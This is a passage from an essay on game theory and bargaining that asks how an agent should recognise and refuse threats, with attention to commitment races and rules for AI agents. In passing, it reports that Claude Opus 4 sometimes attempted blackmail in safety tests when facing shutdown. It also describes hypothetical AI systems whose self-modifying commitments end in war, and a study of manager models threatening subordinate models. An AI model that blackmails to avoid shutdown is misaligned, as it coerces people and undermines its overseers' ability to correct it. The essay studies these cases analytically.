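| Natural $1 rock | $1 | $1 |

No row is best in both columns. The argument proves that every agent does worse than some alternative in some problem, if playing against that same agent counts as a problem. It doesn't show that anything is better than logical decision theory overall, and the essay's author still suspects that nothing is. It also doesn't give you a reason to become a rock, because you would then be a manufactured rock, and only natural rocks get the $9.

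### Whether the game is unfair

One commenter replied that this game lies outside the "fair problem class", the problems where your payoff depends only on your choices and policies. If you and a rock both name $9 and your opponent yields only to the rock, the opponent is responding to your algorithm. The commenter compared this to a game that pays $100 to everyone except those who have ever followed logical decision theory. They lose that game however well they make decisions.

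The essay's author answered that if playing against a logical decision theorist is an unfair problem, then logical decision theorists are unfair agents. Praising them as the best agents for fair problems is like calling a hare the best racer in a tortoise-only race. To repair the argument, the author suggested admitting an agent only if playing against it belongs to whatever class of problems one considers fair. The argument still works for the agents that remain.

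The complaint about unfairness is awkward for anyone who recommends the origin test. A target who uses the test treats two identical demands differently because of how the demanders came to make them, so he presents demanders with an unfair problem in the same sense. He can say he does this deliberately, to discourage manufactured commitments. But then he can't dismiss the rock's $9 on the grounds that it came from an opponent who cares about origins, since he is such an opponent himself.

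Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, reaches a similar conclusion without an opponent who cares which algorithm you use. You may take one of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $2,000 if a certain decision theory forbids taking it, and nothing if the theory permits taking it. If the theory recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while anyone who takes the other box gets $2,000. If it recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while anyone who takes the other box gets $1,000. Whoever fills the boxes has to work out what the theory recommends but doesn't need to know whether you follow it, so the boxes are the same for everybody and your payoff depends only on which one you take.

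Skalse considers two responses. The first is that followers of different theories face different problems, because a person who knows which theory she follows can predict her own choice and so has different beliefs from someone who follows another. The second is that the theory is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would otherwise get nothing. He finds both responses plausible but thinks both have difficulties. Either way, his example involves no demands and no relevant history, so it supports the general claim that every theory can lose but doesn't settle how to treat commitments made in order to look unconditional.

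### How far back to look

An agent can send an immovable representative instead of making itself immovable. A participant in the discussion of Samin's advice mentioned customer service staff whose job is to send complaining customers away with nothing and never refer a call upwards. The clerk really can't concede anything. But if the firm gave her no authority because it expected customers to give up, the firm is the one bargaining, and it chose to be immovable. Another participant made the same point about an agent who becomes immovable for a single encounter and enjoys the winnings afterwards.

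*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), likewise holds that rocks with ultimatums are either as stupid as real rocks or made by more intelligent beings, who are then the real bargaining partners. A commenter on the essay explained that it can make sense to refuse a rock that will never know you refused, because the refusal is aimed at the earlier decision to make the rock. If the maker considered how people like you would respond, your refusal made that decision less attractive.

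This is why a demand can still be a threat under the origin test after the machine's maker is gone. Suppose Alice inherits her machine from an uncle and can't switch it off. She never wanted to threaten anyone, but he built it because he expected targets to pay, so its demand is still a threat, though perhaps his rather than hers. The same would be true if she had inherited only a stubborn temper that he had drilled into the family because it got results.

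Cases where nobody intended anything are harder. Suppose bad-tempered people get more food because others give way to them, and they raise more children, who are also bad-tempered. After many generations, bad temper is common, but only because people gave way to it. Nobody chose it or adopted it as a strategy. We then have to decide whether a commitment's "origin" means somebody's purpose or the commitment's dependence on targets who give in.

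| | Somebody arranged it so that targets would give in | It would have existed even if targets had never given in |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's machine, or one inherited from her uncle | Yes | No |
| Clerk with no authority, so that customers give up | Yes | No |
| Cashier who may not haggle, to keep the queue moving | No | Yes |
| Temper that spread because people gave way to it | No | No |
| Boulder loosened by rain | No | Yes |

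An inherited bad temper is a natural boulder if origin means the purpose a trait was made for. Samin's wording mostly supports this reading, since his natural boulders are ones that nobody shaped in order to influence other agents. If origin instead means dependence on other people's concessions, the temper counts as manufactured, even though nobody made it deliberately. This second reading fits the reason for refusing better, because a trait that spread by winning concessions will become rarer once people stop making them. But refusing helps only later generations, and Bob has to deal with someone who already has the temper.

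Judging commitments by their purpose also leaves a gap for people who commit themselves without understanding why it benefits them. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* did not address this gap when it was published, but its author noticed it a few days later and called it a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose Bob refuses all rocks except those who became rocks before they realised that he would make this exception. The exception can't encourage anyone to become a rock, because it excludes everyone who knew about it. It also saves Bob $9,000 whenever he meets someone it covers, so he seems to have no reason not to make it. But then Alice collects $1,000 if she committed herself on a hunch, and nothing if she worked out the advantages first.

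DiGiovanni quotes Udell, who found a similar situation reassuring. Udell argued that an agent could beat a careful reasoner this way only "by accident", by modifying itself before it understood why that was valuable. This is less reassuring if such accidents are common. If those who commit by accident do well, others will imitate them or descend from them, as with the bad-tempered families.

We can't close the gap by requiring that targets' past concessions had no influence, because that would count harmless commitments as threats. A baker sticks to his prices partly because customers have always paid them. His refusal to haggle depends on targets giving in, yet he isn't threatening his customers, because those who don't pay are no worse off than if he had never opened. So we can use the origin test to check whether a commitment would have existed anyway, but we still need a baseline to judge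 whether it harms the target.

### The same test applied to the target

Like Alice's machine, Bob's refusal was designed to change the other side's behavior. He adopted it because he expected threateners to give up when they heard about it. If Alice applied the origin test to him, she would conclude that she should ignore his refusal and build the machine anyway.

A commenter on Samin's advice made this objection in general terms. The target and the threatener each have to decide whether to let their strategy depend on the other's. Bob gains by refusing whatever Alice has done, if this leads her not to threaten him, and Alice gains by committing whatever Bob will do, if this leads him to pay. DiGiovanni makes the same point in reply to people who expect a threatener to lower her demands when she sees that the target has committed himself. Their reasoning, DiGiovanni says, "can just be turned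 on its head" by whoever commits to the high demand.

In the table, looking first means finding out what the other side has committed to before deciding.

| | Bob refuses without looking | Bob looks first, and pays if Alice has committed |
|---|---|---|
| Alice commits without looking | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 |
| Alice looks first, and commits only if Bob will pay | Alice $0, Bob $0 | Unsettled: each waits for the other |

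Whoever doesn't look gets the better deal from someone who does, but if neither looks, both get the worst outcome. This resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but both crash if neither swerves.

Alice and Bob can still crash even though their stakes differ. Alice expects to do better by committing without looking if she thinks more than a third of targets look first and pay. Bob expects to do better by refusing without looking if he thinks that fewer than a tenth of possible demanders have committed without looking, and that the others would do so if they knew he paid committers. Suppose Alice estimates that half of all targets look first and pay, and Bob estimates that 5% of demanders have committed without looking and that the rest would if they knew he paid. Given those estimates, it is sensible for Alice to commit and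 for Bob to refuse, and as a result Alice loses $500 and Bob loses $10,000.

Some people hope that sufficiently rational agents will avoid this by being updateless, which means following the policy that looked best before they learned anything about the other side. An updateless agent can still learn, but it decides in advance which information should affect its actions. DiGiovanni answers that two such agents would each refuse to let their demands depend on the other's, so they would be playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves. The more each expects the other to swerve, the more reason it has to drive straight, and they may not start with the same expectations. He thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but for reasons other than updatelessness.

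*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how the incentive to commit early can turn into a race. It considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether their present options result from someone's past malice. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Among such agents, the one who commits first controls the other. Order here depends on what each agent knows rather than on clock time, so an agent is late if it already knows about the other's commitment when it makes its own. Each therefore wants to commit before thinking much, and may commit to something foolish.

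The 2025 essay on superintelligence argues that an agent need not rush to commit and can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before finding out what the other side has done. Its author later became less sure, because an agent that thinks hard about its opponent might accurately imagine the opponent's commitment without meaning to.

Kokotajlo's bullies and cowards by definition ignore how their options arose, so they can't use the origin test. An agent that uses it is no longer a coward in his sense. But if both sides use it, each can point out that the other made its commitment to gain an advantage, and the test doesn't determine who should yield.

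If Alice respects Bob's refusal, both end up where they would have been if she had never thought of the button, but if Bob respects her commitment, he ends up $1,000 worse off than that. This is a good reason to say that Alice should yield, but it comes from the no-threat baseline, not from the origin of either commitment.

Even that baseline doesn't help much with the $9 rock. If the two players never meet, both get nothing, so a demand that leaves the other player $1 makes him better off. To call it a threat, we have to compare it with a fair share, presumably $5. Kokotajlo describes what can happen when two agents choose different standards of fairness. Two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One regards a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, and the other if it exceeds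 the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are two standard formulas for dividing a gain, and they can give different shares. Many years later the systems meet, and each finds that the other has committed to what it considers bullying. They end up in an all-out war, although both made their commitments in order to resist threats.

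## Refusal rules that try to do without a baseline

Kokotajlo's two AI systems go to war because each measures the other's demand against its own idea of a fair share. They would have less to fight about if they could recognise a threat without measuring it against anything. Several proposals seem to make this possible, based on why the speaker chose the harm, what she loses by it, how often the target should give in, or how much power she has. Most of them still need a comparison, though sometimes an easier one.

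### Why the speaker chose the harm

Under the purpose rule, a demand is a threat if the speaker chose the harm because the target dislikes it. A participant in an online discussion of threats gave the example of someone building an interstellar highway through your planet. The builder is threatening you if they would have gone around the planet had you not cared about it, but not if they chose the route because it is the shortest, however much you mind.

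The philosopher Grant Lamond gives a similar condition, which Anderson quotes and criticises in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. It requires that the threatener propose the harm "because the consequence is unwelcome to the recipient". Anderson objects that this covers trivial cases. A colleague who says he will keep humming until you lend him a pen meets the condition, but he is only being rude. The objection matters less to Bob, since he loses very little by refusing a trivial threat.

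To apply the rule, we ask what Alice would do if Bob didn't mind losing his money. The responsive threatener would then have no reason to choose that harm, so her demand is a threat. When the harm is independent, Alice would still press the button for her $800, so her demand isn't a threat.

To say whether the unconditional committer is making a threat, we have to decide whose dislike counts. She designed her machine to destroy money because people in general hate losing it, which makes the demand a threat. But she never considered Bob in particular, and the machine would have ruined him even if he alone had been indifferent, so if only his dislike counts, the demand is not a threat.

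So the purpose rule has a baseline, which is what the speaker would have done if the target hadn't minded. Elhauge's test is similar, but its baseline is what the speaker would have done if he couldn't make demands and the target still minded. The two tests give different results when the speaker acts from spite. Suppose a neighbour hates Bob and is going to break his windows, but offers to refrain for $100. Under the purpose rule, the demand is a threat, because the neighbour chose the harm because Bob dislikes it. Under Elhauge's test, it is a warning with an offer, because he would have broken the windows even if he couldn't demand money, and refusing only gets them broken. To exclude spite, the purpose rule would have to require that the neighbour chose the harm in order to be paid, which is roughly Nozick's condition about motive.

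The purpose rule also covers some refusals that most people would defend. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. A responder who turns down $1 does so to hurt the proposer, and it works because he wants the money. Another participant in the discussion therefore asked why announcing that you will reject unfair splits isn't a threat, and nobody had a clear answer. Under the rule as worded, the announcement counts as a threat. We could exempt the responder by saying that the proposer had no claim to $9, but then we are using a fair share as the baseline.

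### What the harm costs the speaker

A commenter on Samin's advice worried that people who refuse threats would ignore "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house", and suggested a cost rule. Under this rule, a demand is not a threat if carrying out the stated consequence leaves the speaker no worse off than if she had never made the demand, because she is then only promising to do what suits her.

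Suppose a borrower who owes $200,000 stops paying. The lender can repossess the house and sell it for $180,000, which leaves $165,000 after $15,000 in costs. It would get nothing by not acting, so the lender's demand for payment isn't a threat under the cost rule. It isn't one under the purpose rule either, because the lender wants the money from the sale and would repossess even if the borrower were glad to leave.

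A landlord's demand for rent works the same way. If the rent is $1,000 a month, eviction costs $1,500 and a new tenant is waiting, evicting a tenant who won't pay earns the landlord $10,500 over the next year. He would evict just as readily if the tenant were happy to leave.

Both verdicts depend on the market. Suppose the house is in a dying town and would sell for only $10,000. The lender would then lose $5,000 by repossessing it, and the only reason to do so would be to make borrowers pay. Similarly, a landlord gains nothing from emptying a flat that nobody else wants. Under both rules these demands become threats, yet few people would say that a borrower may keep the house and stop paying because the town has emptied.

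We get a more sensible answer if we judge the borrower's policy from before he took the loan. If lenders had known he would stop paying once his house lost its value, nobody would have lent him $200,000. The loan and the later demand are then parts of one exchange, which left him better off than no loan would have. But this answer requires moving the comparison back to the day he borrowed the money.

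The lender might reply that repossessing even a worthless house benefits him, because other borrowers see it and are more likely to repay. If we count that benefit, his demand is no longer a threat under the cost rule. But then neither is the demand of a gang that burns down one shop to keep the others paying. To treat the two cases differently, we have to say that the lender has a right to the money and the gang doesn't, which relies on the moral baseline.

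Harms that the speaker can inflict at little or no loss to herself are a more serious problem. If Alice lost nothing by pressing her button, pressing it would leave her no worse off than if she had never made the demand. The cost rule would then exempt her, although she would never have touched the button without the hope of $1,000. Anderson points out that the implausibility Ellsberg saw in most threats largely disappears if the speaker is so powerful that she loses almost nothing by inflicting the harm. The cost rule therefore exempts some of the most believable threats.

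One repair would be to exempt a speaker only if carrying out the harm leaves her better off than if she had never made the demand. The lender with a saleable house and the landlord with a waiting tenant would still be exempt, but Alice with her free button would not. The table uses the commenter's original rule.

| | Purpose rule | Cost rule |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: responsive threatener | Threat | Threat |
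| Case 2: unconditional committer | Depends on whose dislike counts | Depends on whether she would have built the machine without the demand |
| Case 3: independent harm | Not a threat | Not a threat |
| Alice makes the demand only to get paid, and her button costs nothing | Threat | Not a threat |
| Neighbour who would break the windows anyway, out of spite | Threat, unless we exclude spite | Not a threat |
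| Lender who recovers $165,000, or landlord with a new tenant waiting | Not a threat | Not a threat |
| Lender or landlord who loses money by acting | Threat | Threat, unless reputation counts |

The cost rule is one of Armstrong's conditions for extortion, used on its own. "Never having made it" is the same as his default, so it raises the same questions about what Alice would have done and when we start counting.

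### Giving in some of the time

Samin proposes a different rule, which he takes from Yudkowsky. Bob gives in to unfair demands with a probability low enough that the other side would have done better by being fair. In principle, Bob then doesn't have to decide whether a demand is a threat.

Yudkowsky (2016) explains the idea in *Ultimatum Game* using a split of $10. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If she rejected every offer below $5, she and a proposer with a slightly different idea of fairness would often both end up with nothing. If she accepted every offer, she would get lowball offers.

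An offer of $4 leaves the proposer with $6. If she accepts with probability p, he expects $6 × p, which is less than the fair $5 as long as p is below 5/6. She therefore accepts with a probability just under 5/6, or about 83%. An offer of $1 leaves him with $9, so she accepts with a probability just under 5/9. In general, she accepts an offer of q dollars with a probability just under 5/(10 − q).

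The proposer can't gain by offering less than $5, but the responder still usually accepts a low offer. In the experiments Yudkowsky cites, people reject low offers much more often.

| Offer | Highest acceptance rate that doesn't reward the offer | Acceptance rate in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | Just under 5/6 (83%) | 79% |
| $3 | Just under 5/7 (71%) | 45% |
| $2 | Just under 5/8 (62.5%) | 27% |
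| $1 | Just under 5/9 (56%) | 20% |

He suggests that the harshness may make sense if some responders are soft. Suppose most responders accept $3 with 70% probability, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but a few accept it with 90% probability, which gives him $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is soft, the proposer does better by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5. Responders who want to prevent this have to accept $3 less often.

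People also accept $2 far more often if they know the experimenter has barred higher offers. So they seem to judge an offer partly by what else the proposer could have offered, which is a kind of baseline.

Samin applies the method to a game of Chicken. If neither driver swerves, they crash and each loses 100. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each an average of 2, which Samin treats as fair. If the other driver has committed himself to going straight and you swerve with probability p, he expects 5p − 100(1 − p), which is less than 2 when p is below 102/105. You can therefore swerve 97% of the time and still leave him worse off than with the coin. You then lose about 4 on average, compared with 100 if you never swerve.

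The method looks good here because a crash is terrible for the threatener. Alice, by contrast, loses only $500 by pressing her button, so her demand is worthwhile once the chance of payment is above one third, as with her thousand machines. To deter her, Bob can therefore pay only about a third of the time, and a demand she makes anyway costs him about $7,000 on average. If pressing the button cost her nothing, any chance of payment would make the demand worthwhile, and he would have to refuse every time.

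Even so, the method works better than flat refusal when some demanders are unconditional committers. Responsive threateners who understand Bob still leave him alone, and each committer costs him $7,000 instead of $10,000. He does better than someone who always pays as long as committers make up less than one seventh of possible demanders. For a flat refuser, the limit is one tenth.

### The fair share inside the method

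All this assumed that Alice's fair gain is $0, which is what she gets if she leaves Bob alone. That assumption works badly when the harm is independent, because Alice then expects at least $800 whatever Bob does, and no probability of payment can push her expected gain below $0. If Bob insists on giving her no reward for the demand, he never pays and loses $10,000.

Suppose instead that the fair starting point is the $800 Alice would have earned anyway. Splitting the gain equally gives a price of $5,400, halfway between her $800 and Bob's $10,000. Alice is asking for only $1,000, so Bob should accept every time. Bob's probability of accepting the same demand is therefore zero or one, depending on the starting point.

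Yudkowsky suggests that the fair amount could be the Shapley value, a standard formula that gives each player the average of what she adds to a group over every order in which its members could join. With two players, each gets what she could have had alone plus half the gain from cooperating. To use the formula, we need to know what "alone" means for Alice and her button. Yudkowsky also says that nobody has derived his solution from a formal decision theory, so the fair share comes from outside the method.

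A commenter proposed a simpler rule that doesn't seem to depend on fairness: you accept an offer with a probability equal to the fraction of the money you are offered. The proposer's expected share is then greatest when he offers half. Samin agrees that this works but points out that it wastes more money, since you accept $4 out of $10 only 40% of the time. The rule also still needs a zero point from which to measure the fractions, and the commenter saw no immediate way to extend it to threats.

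Bob needs to know the other side's payoffs as well. Samin's advice for a target who knows nothing about them is not to give in. If the target knows a little, he can give in with a probability that he is sure is too low to encourage the demand. This is safe against responsive threateners, who will leave such a target alone if they can read him. But it means that the method turns into flat refusal exactly when Bob can't tell a responsive threatener from a committer or a competitor. (Yudkowsky makes an exception for nature, since nobody should reject a field because it yields too little grain, so the origin of the harm matters here too.)

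Another commenter worried that someone who revises his idea of fairness when his offers keep failing would be exploitable, but that never revising it could waste nearly as much as flat refusal in complicated negotiations. Samin thinks that adults dealing with strangers probably shouldn't revise it, and certainly not towards an unequal split. Keeping it fixed protects them from manipulation, but it doesn't bring Kokotajlo's two systems closer together.

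### Where bargaining starts

Economists call the starting point the disagreement point, which is the result if negotiations fail. John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution takes this point as given. His 1953 model lets each player choose a threat, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give an example in which players can pay each other. Two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One vendor earns $3 per customer and the other earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally.

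| | Second vendor at the airport | Second vendor at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor at the airport | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
| First vendor at the beach | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

Left to themselves, both go to the beach and earn $400 between them. They would earn $680 if the first had the beach to himself. To divide the $680, Kalai and Kalai split the game into two parts:

- In the competitive part, each player's payoff is half of the difference between their earnings. The first vendor wants to get as far ahead as he can, and the second wants to stop him. Both choose the beach, which gives +$100 to the first and −$100 to the second.
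- In the cooperative part, each gets half of the total. The best total is $680, or $340 each.

Adding the parts gives $440 and $240, so the first vendor keeps the beach and pays the second $160. These payoffs are the cooperative-competitive, or "coco", value. Starting from the $300 and $100 they earn at the beach and dividing the extra $280 equally gives the same figures. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) reports that all the major solutions with variable threats agree in such games. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a formula for games with more players that also takes account of threats.

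The result seems reasonable for hot dogs, but not for Alice's button. In the competitive part, pressing it puts Alice $9,500 ahead of Bob, and half of that is $4,750. In the cooperative part, the best option is to leave Bob's money alone, which adds nothing for either of them. Her value is therefore $4,750. On this view, Bob should pay her that much not to press, which is more than the $1,000 she asks for.

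*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by Diffractor, objects to this. Suppose you acquire a way of hurting someone that you are indifferent to using and that he would pay $1,000 to avoid. The coco value then gives you another $500, so everyone has a reason to invent nastier weapons. Diffractor blames the axiom that having more options should never reduce what a player gets. Kalai and Kalai find this axiom natural for an arbiter who wants players to reveal their options. That is reasonable when the option is a second hot-dog pitch, but the axiom is much less attractive when the option is a way to hurt someone.

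Diffractor suggests starting instead from what each side would want to do if talks failed. A responsive threatener who hadn't yet committed would leave Bob's money alone, so there is nothing to bargain over and he pays nothing. When the harm is independent, she would press the button for $800, and an equal split again gives a price of $5,400. But a game can have many such fallback outcomes, and Diffractor has no principled way of choosing between them. A commenter suggested using whatever actually happens when bargaining fails, but pointed out that nobody observes the outcome of an avoided conflict.

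For the committer, as with the predicted baseline, the fallback depends on whether we look before or after she builds her machine.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed another solution, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. It is simplest when one player can act and the other can only pay. The player who acts gets what she could earn by choosing what is best for herself, and the other pays her just enough to choose the outcome with the greatest total payoff.

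The responsive threatener would do best for herself by leaving the button alone, so she gets $0. When the harm is independent, Alice would earn $800 by pressing the button, so Bob owes her $800, or slightly more so that she prefers not to press it. Her demand for $1,000 is then about $200 too high. Making the button more destructive doesn't change either payment.

When both players can act, the method averages two calculations, one with each player moving first. In each, the first mover extracts as much as she can from a second player who simply does what is best for himself. The ROSE value resists buttons that destroy money whatever the target does, but Diffractor admits it is weaker against conditional threats.

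The committer's machine is a conditional threat. Suppose Alice can either leave Bob alone or run a machine that destroys his money unless he pays her $1,000. If she moves first, she can extract $1,000. If he moves first, he can avoid losing anything. ROSE averages the two outcomes, so the machine earns her $500. That amount depends on how much she demands, not on how badly she can hurt him.

The method also has an odd consequence for honest trade. A commenter gave the example of a baker who has already baked a loaf and must either sell it to one customer or throw it away. He would earn nothing by just suiting himself, so the customer owes him only a cent. If they had bargained before he spent $1 on ingredients, she would have owed him $1.01. An honest baker therefore gets a fair price only if the game starts before he buys the ingredients. The predicted baseline has the same dating problem.

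ROSE removes part of the usual dependence on a disagreement point. In bargaining problems where the players must agree on an outcome or get nothing, making disagreement worse for you doesn't change the result unless it also allows the other side to demand more. In Diffractor's example, two negotiators learn that sharks will eat them if they fail to agree. They should usually stick to the deal they already had in mind. The disagreement point still matters as a limit, because you can walk away if the other side asks for too much.

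### Starting from the other party's absence

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that parties should bargain from what each could expect if the other were absent. This starting point gives threats no value. Without Alice, Bob keeps his $10,000, so he owes her nothing in any of the three cases, as under Frankfurt's subtraction.

| Starting point | Bob's payment in case 1 | Bob's payment in case 3 |
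|---|---|---|
| The harshest useful threat (Nash's variable threats, coco value) | $4,750 | $5,400 |
| What each would really do if talks failed | $0 | $5,400 |
| What Alice would earn by suiting herself (ROSE value) | $0 | $800 |
| Bob's position if Alice were absent (Gauthier) | $0 | $0 |

One objection is that Alice has no reason to accept such a starting point if she can do better. When the harm is independent, she can refuse to bargain on these terms and press the button for $800. Consistency is also a problem if she gains by ruining a competitor. Without Bob, she would have an extra $1,300, which is what his ruin brings her before she pays to press the button. No agreement can give her that much and also leave him with all of his money.

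Gauthier answered with a story about masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves promise to go on serving them. The masters would save the cost of chains and whips. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to keep a promise they made only to escape the whips. A bargain that starts from coercion is unstable once the coercion stops. This argument is persuasive for people who need each other's willing cooperation for years, but less so for Alice, who needs only one payment.

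### Looking at the coercer's power

Anderson thinks philosophers need baselines because they focus on the target rather than the coercer. If we define coercion by its effect on the target's options, we need a baseline to distinguish a robber from a bookseller who asks a high price for a first edition of *On Liberty*. He proposes looking at the coercer's power and how she uses it.

He argues that Nozick's conditions include too little about the coercer. A man with a real gun and a child with an obvious toy gun can both announce a consequence, intend it to change what you do and believe that it will, but only the man can coerce you. His power to injure you puts at risk nearly everything else you might want to do, and he uses that power to make handing over your wallet necessary for any of it.

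On this account, coercion needn't succeed or even change what the target does. Most people would obey the criminal law without its penalties, but the law still constrains them. Coercion also doesn't have to be wrong. Anderson wants a concept that covers both the robber and the police officer who stops him at gunpoint, because we need such a concept to explain why the state may stop private groups from using force even for good causes.

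Anderson's account has advantages as an account of coercion, but Bob can't use it as a refusal rule. Alice has the same button in all three cases and uses it to get his money, so presumably she coerces him each time. If he refused all coercion, he would lose as much as he does under the moral baseline. He would also have to defy the police officer, and probably the mortgage lender, since courts and bailiffs enforce the repossession. This isn't an objection to Anderson's account, because he doesn't suggest that targets should refuse all coercion.

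Considering Alice's power can still help Bob decide whether to pay. An imitation gun may work because people know what real guns can do, but a bluffer who is found out has angered his target and shown that he can't carry out his threat. So Bob can ask whether Alice would have dared to bluff. He can also ask what happens after he pays. Someone who escapes a flood is out of danger, but a coercer may keep her power and return with a larger demand. If Alice keeps her button and asks for $1,000 every month, Bob will have paid $10,000 by the tenth month and will have nothing left for her to destroy.

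Anderson comes closest to removing the baseline, at least for force and violence. We can ask whether Alice can injure Bob, and whether she is using that ability to direct him, without deciding what would otherwise have happened. Anderson admits that economic and social power also matter, and for those we seem likely to need a baseline again. An employer who stops paying wages and a bookseller who keeps his book both withhold something that another person wants. To say that only the employer is using power over someone, we will probably have to ask what each would have provided anyway, or what each owed.

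## Writing a threat-refusal rule for an AI system

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent manage his finances. The agent is a program built on a language model that reads his messages and can pay people on his behalf. If he tells it to refuse threats, it may have to respond to a demand that expires before it can reach him. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to decide in advance which demands it covers, whose losses count, what the agent may assume about the other party, and what it should do if it can't classify a demand.

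The choice of baseline largely determines which demands the rule covers. Whoever writes the rule must separately decide whose losses count. An agent that counts only Bob's losses will ignore somebody who threatens to hurt a stranger unless Bob pays. If it counts everybody's losses equally, anyone able to hurt a stranger can use that threat to put pressure on Bob.

The decision is harder when one developer's model acts for many people. Suppose Alice sends her machines to the thousand households, and 700 of them use the same model, which refuses all such demands. Even if the other 300 households pay, she takes in $300,000 but loses $350,000 on the refusals. If she knows this beforehand, she has no reason to send the machines.

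A developer who wants to protect all its customers therefore has a reason to make the model refuse, whereas an agent that serves only Bob should pay once the machine has arrived. If Alice misjudges the model and sends her machines anyway, refusal will have failed to deter her and the 700 households will lose $10,000 each. Bob might reasonably ask before he signs up whether the model will refuse or pay.

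The agent also needs some idea of how the other party behaves, and that party may be another AI system. In *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested what manager models do when a subordinate model refuses a task. They found that responses differed clearly by developer and that Anthropic's models didn't escalate to threats. If such differences hold outside the test, knowing which model sent a demand would help Bob's agent guess why it was made, but a sender can claim to be any model.

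### Where developers could put such a rule

A threat-refusal rule fits naturally in the document where a developer sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and published a new version in January 2026. In *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, Nolan (2026) described the change as a move away from a simple list of rules.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. It says clear rules make most sense when errors would be so serious that people need to predict and check the model's behaviour, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation".

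That last reason fits threats well, because a model that judges every demand on its merits will pay Alice each time and so encourage more demands. This argument fits the policy test better than the moral baseline because it concerns what a model's known behaviour encourages. But it is an argument about rules in general, and a rule about threats would still need a baseline to identify them.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it describes as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). A threat-refusal rule could go there too.

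Developers also need rules about the threats their own models make. Palat reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that Claude Opus 4 sometimes attempted blackmail in 2025 safety tests when it faced shutdown. A ban on making threats can be broad because a model loses little by never threatening anyone, but a broad rule about refusing threats can leave Bob without a van or a workforce.

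### Giving threateners something harmless to threaten

Bob could also try to make refusal less harmful when a threatener carries out the threat. Caspar Oesterheld and four colleagues test a way to do this in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (April 2026).

In one example, Alice says she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has already told his agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as being as bad as the advertisements. This is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that gives threateners something harmless to threaten. Alice can now threaten to burn the $100 instead, which would cost her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

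With the button from case 1, the harmless substitute would be for Alice to burn $500, which is what pressing the button costs her. Suppose Bob's agent pays six times out of ten:

| | Alice threatens to press the button | Alice threatens to burn $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's average loss | $4,600 | $600 |
| Alice's average gain | $400 | $400 |

A surrogate goal is no substitute for a refusal rule, because Bob still pays as often as before. It only removes the $10,000 loss when the agent refuses. It might also attract a few more demands, since some people who wouldn't ruin Bob might be willing to burn their own money.

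Alice has to believe that the agent treats the two outcomes alike. Even then, she does equally well with either threat, so she might stay with the button. Oesterheld and his colleagues suggest that the agent could give in slightly less often to ordinary threats, which would give her a reason to switch. But this also changes how the agent responds to someone who has never noticed the surrogate goal.

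Bob can adopt a surrogate goal without judging the bargaining position. If he instead offered Alice a fixed sum to leave him in peace, he would have to estimate what she could otherwise get from him. A surrogate goal leaves her prospects unchanged, so he doesn't need to work out whether she is likely to threaten him or whether she should.

A surrogate goal does require some idea of what a threat is. The paper describes the threatened action as something harmful that the other agent would "otherwise not be interested in", which is close to Elhauge's no-threat baseline. When the harm is independent, Alice wants to press the button because it earns her $800. Burning her own money would earn her nothing, so she has no reason to switch to that. An unconditional committer whose machine is already running can't switch. So a surrogate goal protects Bob only from people who chose the harm to pressure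 him and can still choose a different one.

### The experiments

Oesterheld and his colleagues generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener will do something irrelevant, such as spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

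The models' initial behaviour was a poor guide to how an agent should treat threats. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore pointless threats and give in to highly effective ones. They also specified whose losses count by telling the models to act only for the user and disregard everyone else's interests.

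They then tried four ways of installing the surrogate goal:

- **Simple prompt:** The instructions explain surrogate goals and ask the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it answers ordinary ones. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.
- **Three steps:** The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and then answers the rewritten version. Each step is a separate conversation.
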